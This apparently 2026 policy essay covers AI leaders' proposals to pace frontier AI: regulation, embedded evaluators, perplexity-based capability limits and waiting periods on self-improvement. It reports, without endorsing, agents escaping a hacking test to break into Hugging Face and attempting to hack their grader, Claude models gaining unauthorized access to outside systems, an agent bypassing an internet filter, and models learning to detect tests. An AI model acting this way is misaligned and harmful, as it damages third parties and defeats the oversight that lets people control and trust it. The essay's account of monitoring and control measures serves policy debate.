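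Anthropic's proposal is the hardest of the three to explain as regulatory capture. The company would exempt most small developers, give no immunity to developers who comply, and let states keep their own laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its framework. It was also willing to give blocking power to a government that had just blacklisted it, though the courts might check that power. But Anthropic already publishes risk reports and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and safeguards), so a law requiring them would mean less new work for it than for some competitors. The outside evaluators and the blocking power would still be a real burden.

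Hassabis's plan gives the industry more influence, through its money and its early role in designing the tests. He would exempt models below the frontier, but he promises no exemption for a small company that builds an exceptionally good model. The open-source members of his proposed board might help such a company if they had enough votes, but he does not say how many seats they would get.

Altman's article is too vague to settle the question. If the forum certified only a few suppliers, it would give them a protected world market, but if it certified any competent developer, it might help newcomers sell abroad. OpenAI's domestic plan is clearer. The company wanted Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, which would spare every developer from following several sets of rules but remove any stricter state law. OpenAI did oppose blanket protection from liability. In Axios'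 *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman condemned "doomerism" used to gain power or control. Axios also noted the criticism that OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for rules could favor the leading laboratories.

It is hard to avoid capture completely without leaving some dangerous models untested. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget would fall outside Anthropic's rules even if its model could help someone start a pandemic. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on ability may then make more sense. If that threshold also replaced the financial ones, the rules would match the danger more closely, but they would start to apply to the small companies that Amodei says he wants to help.

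## The September 2026 calls to slow down

In June and July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis mostly discussed who should test or approve a finished model. On September 12, Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Within two days, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed, though they did not all agree to the same thing.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the resignations at Anthropic

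In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Amodei and Pachocki signed. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,386. The signatories worried that AI would soon be doing AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for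 pacing AI progress. They did not mention Hugging Face.

The signatories did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said he would have gone somewhat further. The modest request made the statement easy to sign, but the signatories included people with a large say in what their companies train, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

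They differed about what should happen next. Sutskever said pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Two days after the statement appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but said that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". OpenAI slowed down on its own within three weeks. On August 18 it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, affecting work to prepare its latest models for release. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest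 planned run on hold until August 28. Business Standard attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "critical". OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and began releasing the model on September 3 with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. On August 31, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

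Each company had paused, for weeks rather than months, some of the work in which something had gone wrong or might soon go wrong. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in a motor race, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake, but added that the AI companies had no such formal agreement. He wrote that cynics would suspect the companies of shutting out competitors, cutting their spending before selling shares, or running out of computing power. He thought the companies might also be frightened of what they were seeing.

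Two employees had left Anthropic by early September. Jon Benton complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", and Jacob Coxon, a scientist, warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left before his equity had vested. That made his warning a costly signal, since leaving would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. The warning also reached people who do not usually follow AI safety, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers, who posted about it. The writer Jasmine Sun, speaking on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, thought that fear of misaligned agents had merged with older public anger about data centers.

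### What Amodei argued

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why investing in safety was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening but that its agents could finish some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had written on September 6 that he expected the pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, and that the industry might have to coordinate a slowdown.

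Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be between March and September 2027. He was describing what a swarm might be able to do, so he would not be proved wrong if no such attack happened by then.

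Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not deceive people to any significant extent or carry out serious cyberattacks, and he wrote that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now watch models misbehave and work out why. Amodei wanted them to use a slowdown for alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

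This is a reasonable account of why a pause would be more useful now, but it also supports a stronger conclusion than Amodei's. If current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", researchers could study them for a long time without building more capable ones. In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it was possible to build AI safely.

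Amodei defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and expected progress to "still seem fast".

That is a larger slowdown than it sounds. If models would reach such a level in twelve months at the current pace, developers would have to halve their speed to gain an extra year and cut it to a third to gain two. If the level is only six months away, they would have to cut their speed to a third to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two. Amodei did not name a speed or say how to measure one.

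### The three steps

The first step was for every frontier developer to give *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors, access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

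In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wanted government help because antitrust law might forbid some of these agreements between rivals. He also thought companies should start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected this to go better once evaluators could verify what each company was doing.

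The third step was agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei described several levels, starting with the easiest:

1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
4. a full pause.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that China would not overtake it during a slowdown.

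The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take alone. It committed the company to being watched by an evaluator, but it does not slow anything down, because a company could keep racing even after an evaluator reported it. Amodei also asked everyone to slow down, which depended on competitors, on Congress or the administration, and eventually on Beijing.

### What the others agreed to

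Altman replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes the post in full and remarks that the two men "don't agree on very much". On September 13 Altman added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework for safety but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. He was more willing than Amodei to begin at once, but he was talking about shared standards for monitoring and safety and did not propose a limit on speed.

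Musk said "Dario is right," but his agreement may have been the narrowest. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities would help against misuse by customers but do very little about Amodei's first concern, because a model that a company never releases can still help to build its successor. Musk also reshared a July interview in which he suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.

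Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. He linked it to his own plan for a standards body. He no longer ran Google DeepMind, so he could not promise that Google would slow down. Nadella also supported pacing, while Zuckerberg saw no need for companies to coordinate it.

Trump rejected the calls to slow down. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. During a visit to Ireland he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Altman answered him indirectly by bringing up the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state media were also hostile to the calls.

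Without the president's backing, Amodei's second step lost most of the government support it needed, and there was no one to negotiate his third. Trump moved slightly on September 29, when he and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it as similar to his first step. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

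### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped some of its work again less than two weeks after Altman's posts. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run. By September 25, it had announced that it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate software or browse the web.

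The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. It described the pause as a halt to training OpenAI's latest models. The wording of the pause may be narrower, since "with tool-use" could apply to the whole list, in which case OpenAI could still train models without access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

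On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

Axios had written in July that momentum for pacing had reached "a historic tipping point". After Amodei's essay, Cheng (2026) asked in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* whether this was really a turning point, and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. OpenAI's conduct is the best evidence that something had changed. None of the large companies paused when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI paused twice within about two months and gave up a planned release, even though no law or agreement bound its competitors.

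But each time, OpenAI was reacting to a failure or danger in its own systems. A company that stops because its agents keep escaping may return to full speed once it can control them. Pacing in Amodei's sense would mean going slower even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. OpenAI also had less to lose than it might seem, because it had started selling GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier.

Anthropic's conduct is weaker evidence of a change. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after the essay, Reuters reported. Amodei had never said that releases should stop, and the model was presumably almost finished when he wrote the essay. But by the end of October, Anthropic had not announced that it would slow its own research in response to the essay. In November, it announced a six-week delay in training its next model.

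### Were the calls good for selling shares?

Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering, and the press reported an expected valuation above $2 trillion. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the tension between the company's warning and its plans as unresolved. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, had made a profit for two quarters and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. His complaint in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) was that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

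In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, chief executive of the software company Savvi AI, gave the fullest account of how a slowdown might be profitable. She argued that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but most business customers use far less than the newest models can do. A company that trains fewer models and sells the ones it has will, on her account, earn more, which matters when it is about to show its accounts to public investors. She also thought a slowdown would invite regulation of the cheaper open and Chinese models that undercut the leading companies' prices.

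Others made related arguments without mentioning a share sale. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson (2026) allowed in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls might be sincere, but thought the leading laboratories would also benefit from time to reduce the imbalances, or "overhangs", that rapid improvement had created. Huang had claimed shortly before the essay that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Such a motive might explain frightening statements, but it does not explain why a company would ask to develop its product more slowly.

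If a company could raise its profits by slowing down on its own, it could do so without telling anyone. Chris Selland, who lectures on entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that he expected the pace to moderate anyway, because it makes sense to improve models only as fast as customers can absorb them. The commercial theory explains a public appeal to rivals only if each company would gain from all of them slowing down but lose customers by slowing down alone. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, had this in mind when he called the plan "a cartel by any other name", The Indian Express reported.

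A company that was sincerely frightened would also want everyone to slow down and would fear doing so alone, so the request for coordination is poor evidence of motive either way. Sacrifices a company makes without waiting for others are better evidence.

By that measure, the share-sale theory does not fit OpenAI well. ABC News reported that the company put off its public offering until after 2026 while it worked on safety, and it then withheld a new model. Both decisions could have had selfish reasons. Investors might have been wary of a company whose agents had just attacked another business, and a model that ignores its limits could bring lawsuits. But these reasons depend on the safety problem being real, and neither involves frightening people to raise the share price.

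The theory fits Anthropic better, since it went ahead with its offering and gave up little before November. A defender could reply that expensive safety research requires capital, and that delaying the offering would not make any model safer. Anthropic did take one real risk by letting outsiders into the company with the right to publish bad news when that news could have lowered the value of its shares.

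### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, said nothing was stopping the companies from going slower and asked why they needed the government at all. He told them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He said that demanding the regulations they wanted as a condition of holding back would "look like blackmail".

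Sacks was right that no law makes anyone train a larger model, as OpenAI showed twice. Altman had conceded part of the point when he said there was no need to wait for an exemption. However, Sacks's word "agree" obscures a legal difficulty. One company can decide to stop on its own, but antitrust lawyers might attack an agreement among several, as the consumers' lawsuit did later that month.

The charge of blackmail does not fit the embedded evaluators, because Anthropic promised them without asking for anything in return. It fits the slowdown somewhat better, because Amodei believed the danger might be six to twelve months away but did not say how much Anthropic would slow down if everyone else refused.

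### Could anyone enforce it?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who also spoke on *ModelTalk*, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. The speed limit would be the hardest to check. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. The missile treaties that Amodei cited worked because countries could count missiles by satellite. From outside, a data center where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering everyday questions. Amodei admitted that companies might find ways around limits on what they put into training.

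Embedded evaluators are the best available way to monitor AI companies, since they can see internal work that satellites cannot. Their first test came on October 15, when Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with them. The terms exclude access to customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models.

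These terms are stronger than they might have been. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. After the July attack, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for his company to be one of them, and Anthropic was still in talks with it in October.

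Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about the arrangement's value. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wanted it to continue but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the reports Anthropic's staff produce.

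Karpf had found a deeper problem in the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish what it finds, and customers, investors or legislators may then react, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. At the end of October, no law let anyone else do so on the basis of METR's findings, and OpenAI had promised the same access but not yet provided it.

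## The November 2026 proposals to limit AI capability

In September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down but did not say to what speed or how to measure it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to suggest answers in November. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a level of ability their models would not exceed until developers could monitor them better. On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The same day, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, in which he outlined a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

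By then, Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

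### What perplexity measures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki starts with how companies build language models. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, mostly draw out abilities the model already has. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so he wants developers to measure prediction directly.

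Perplexity does this. A tester takes a text that the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 3 (using another base throughout would give the same perplexity). The average is 2.25, so the perplexity is 2 to the power 2.25, or about 4.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.8 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

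OpenAI publishes the log-perplexity, which is the average before taking the exponential. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and a model at 0.76 gives it about 47 percent. Pachocki associates these numerically small differences with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began producing "groundbreaking results" on them.

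Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could take a similar leap as soon as 2027. Researchers in that field have missed simple insights for years, and a model might find many of them in quick succession. That would produce more capable models, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He concedes that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which was one of Hassabis's reasons at Davos for expecting slower progress. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

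Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at detecting tests, which would make the tests less reliable. He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and a concrete condition for going beyond it. One possible condition is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehavior. He did not name the first limit or say when it should take effect.

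Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he suggested that discussing perplexity could help companies develop the standards they had promised under the White House Accord.

### Why perplexity is hard to use as a limit

Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power, which Anthropic had used as a threshold in its June framework, because a fixed limit on computing allows increasingly capable models as methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, gave this reason for calling perplexity much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that the measure is useful. Developers can also usually estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs,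 so they could predict when they would reach a limit.

Comparing one company's score with another's is harder. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity scores are comparable when models use the same test text and divide it into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, so that the negative log probabilities of its tokens add up to 800 for each. If one model divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model trained heavily on code will do better on a test made of code, whatever its general ability.

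Microsoft's AI chief also said that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true but matters less for a limit on capability, because a model that makes mistakes can still be dangerous.

Perplexity also doesn't measure most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through reasoning and other later training. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity,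 OpenAI could still have released most of what it built up to the end of 2025. A limit would therefore need other tests too, but Pachocki expects those to become outdated, and models may learn to recognize them.

Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor on OpenAI's test is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.5, it has removed a quarter. Pachocki warns that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a fixed margin of safety could become too small without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This supports Pachocki's case for caution, but it also means nobody can say whether stopping at 0.70 would be safe.

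Outsiders cannot check the figures either, because OpenAI calculated them on its internal codebase. A competitor could not run its own model on that code unless OpenAI shared it, and if OpenAI published the code, other companies might train their models on it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data. An evaluator that all the companies trusted could test every model on a secret text, but it would need access to the models before they had finished training.

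Companies now all try to lower their models' perplexity, but under a binding limit, a company close to the threshold would prefer a higher score. It might get one by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards, so an evaluator would have to examine the training process as well as the score.

Still, publishing the numbers was a concession. Pachocki wrote that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked him for sharing more than Anthropic had.

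### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman adopted perplexity in their essay for OpenAI eight days later, calling it "our closest approximation of model IQ". They proposed two principles for shared standards, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

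The requirement for safeguards resembles Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, extended to the whole industry. The limit on AI capability relative to people is more unusual because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. A government could reject such a system's advice on a war or an economic crisis, but its officials would have little basis for doing so if none of them could follow the reasoning.

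Under the proposals, the limits could rise as people become more capable and as confidence in alignment techniques grows. The first condition fits the argument that even perfect alignment would not keep people in control, but the second fits less well. If that argument is right, greater confidence in alignment is not enough to justify a higher limit, because people would also have to understand more of what the system was doing.

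Perplexity cannot show how far a model is ahead of people. For years, language models have been better than people at guessing the next token, even models that were much worse at most other tasks. A limit relative to people would need another measure, and someone would have to decide whether to compare the system with one expert, an expert using AI, or a large organization. Altman seems to regard this as a later problem. In a post on X that NDTV Profit quotes in full, he wrote that monitoring and alignment would limit progress "in the immediate term", but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

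The essay omits most of those details. Altman and Brockman give no number for the first threshold, though they think the test for passing it should focus on whether people can monitor the model. They name nobody to enforce the standards and give government no role in setting them. That is a retreat from Altman's position in July that elected representatives should make the rules. In November he and Brockman wrote only that "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Companies could agree on standards faster than Congress could pass a law, though antitrust law might again get in the way.

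Altman and Brockman also asked every frontier laboratory to match OpenAI's pledge never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean people losing control. Amodei made a similar promise that day, writing that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". In his reply to Amodei, Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely or why he expects to notice if he is wrong. The same objection applies to OpenAI. To act on the pledge, its leaders would have to conclude that the approach they had spent years and many billions of dollars on would lead to people losing control. An agreed test of whether people can monitor a model would make that conclusion harder to avoid, but OpenAI has not yet proposed one.

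### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei turned to Congress instead. Amodei described his list as an early outline of possible legislation. The fullest summary is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
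2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
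5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei had gone well beyond the framework Anthropic published in June, in which the agency's main powers were over releases. A law about releases would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

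Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, the opposite of what OpenAI had proposed in its June plan. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the law. These positions would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits.

Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but objected that the requirements might have little force, because the major laboratories already test their models before release and a company that wants to deceive a regulator can write a risk report that satisfies the rules without revealing much. He pointed out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's AI law separate from its own policy, which he thought showed that a company may submit one document to the authorities and follow another.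 He also thought companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access implied by the term "employee-like", partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, worried instead that a regulator would have too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports his complaint that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expected companies with large legal departments to shape the rules and keep others out.

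His first point is serious, since an official who can stop a training run could use that power to punish a company or favor its rival. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures, which would help if courts could review their decisions. The charge that the rules would exclude competitors applies less strongly to a waiting period, because a company that is not advancing the frontier would not have to wait.

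To critics who say a slowdown would help China, Amodei replied that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills on chip exports and security. Trump is a more immediate obstacle to Amodei's domestic proposals. Even with Democrats in charge, Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact them.

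### How the waiting period would work

Amodei's fourth principle is the most direct attempt so far to limit recursive self-improvement. It would add a wait before each new model could help build its successor, giving human researchers time to study it. Amodei compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Pachocki's proposal would stop companies at an agreed level of ability, while Amodei's would let them continue but limit how quickly each generation could follow the last.

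The wait would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose that work on each generation cannot start until the wait after the previous one is over. If a generation takes 300 days to build, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a fifth. If AI could build one in ten days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 70 days, and a company could build about five generations a year instead of about 36. With a 14-day wait, it could still build about 15.

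The real effect would probably be smaller, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during the wait. It could also improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to trigger the rule. A regulator would have to add these steps together, using a measure of progress that companies could not easily dispute. Perplexity might help, but only for measuring gains in pretraining.

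Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it still allows work on safety and security. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that this exception makes the rule hard to trust because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The distinction can be difficult even for an honest company. For example, a better tool for finding errors in training code would make a model safer and also help engineers train the next one faster.

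### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, moving the start from November to January. The headlines at Scripps News and on Nolan's article described a pause in releases instead. As a separate measure, Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better, according to Tech Trenches. Customers may not notice the pretraining delay until well into 2027, because a new model needs further training and testing before it goes on sale.

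Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he also wrote that no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore closer to what Amodei means by pacing than OpenAI's pauses were.

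Anthropic continued smaller research projects and moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work. Mynavi News reports that it was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring that its most sensitive models be trained and run on tightly restricted computer clusters. Moving skilled people is probably a better sign of its priorities than the delay alone, because they cannot spend the same hours making models more capable.

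Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase nearly half of a three-month lead for Anthropic, or more than two-thirds of a two-month lead. Amodei estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models at most, so six weeks would be about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

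The delay looks much smaller next to the extra year or two he hoped for in September. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, Anthropic would have to stop for half of each year to return to its earlier pace. Even if all its work had stopped for six weeks, it would have made more progress in the other 46 weeks than in a full year at the old speed.

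Tech Trenches questions whether anyone could confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and will not see pretraining begin. The METR employees working inside Anthropic could presumably check both, if the company lets them see the schedule. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

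The same filing gives some reason to doubt that Amodei announced the delay to help sell shares. Anthropic had listed the delay among its business risks before the offering, and he promoted it as a safety measure only after the company had raised its money. But he still had reason to care about the share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding it that day, so it is unclear how investors judged the delay.

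Anthropic and Google kept releasing new models. Anthropic put out Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before the listing. Google had introduced four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

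## How competition is said to drive what leaders say and do

The heads of AI companies have mostly offered to slow down only if somebody else acts first. They usually cite competition with one another or with China. Anthropic, however, delayed its next model in November 2026 without waiting for anyone else.

### Conditional offers to slow down

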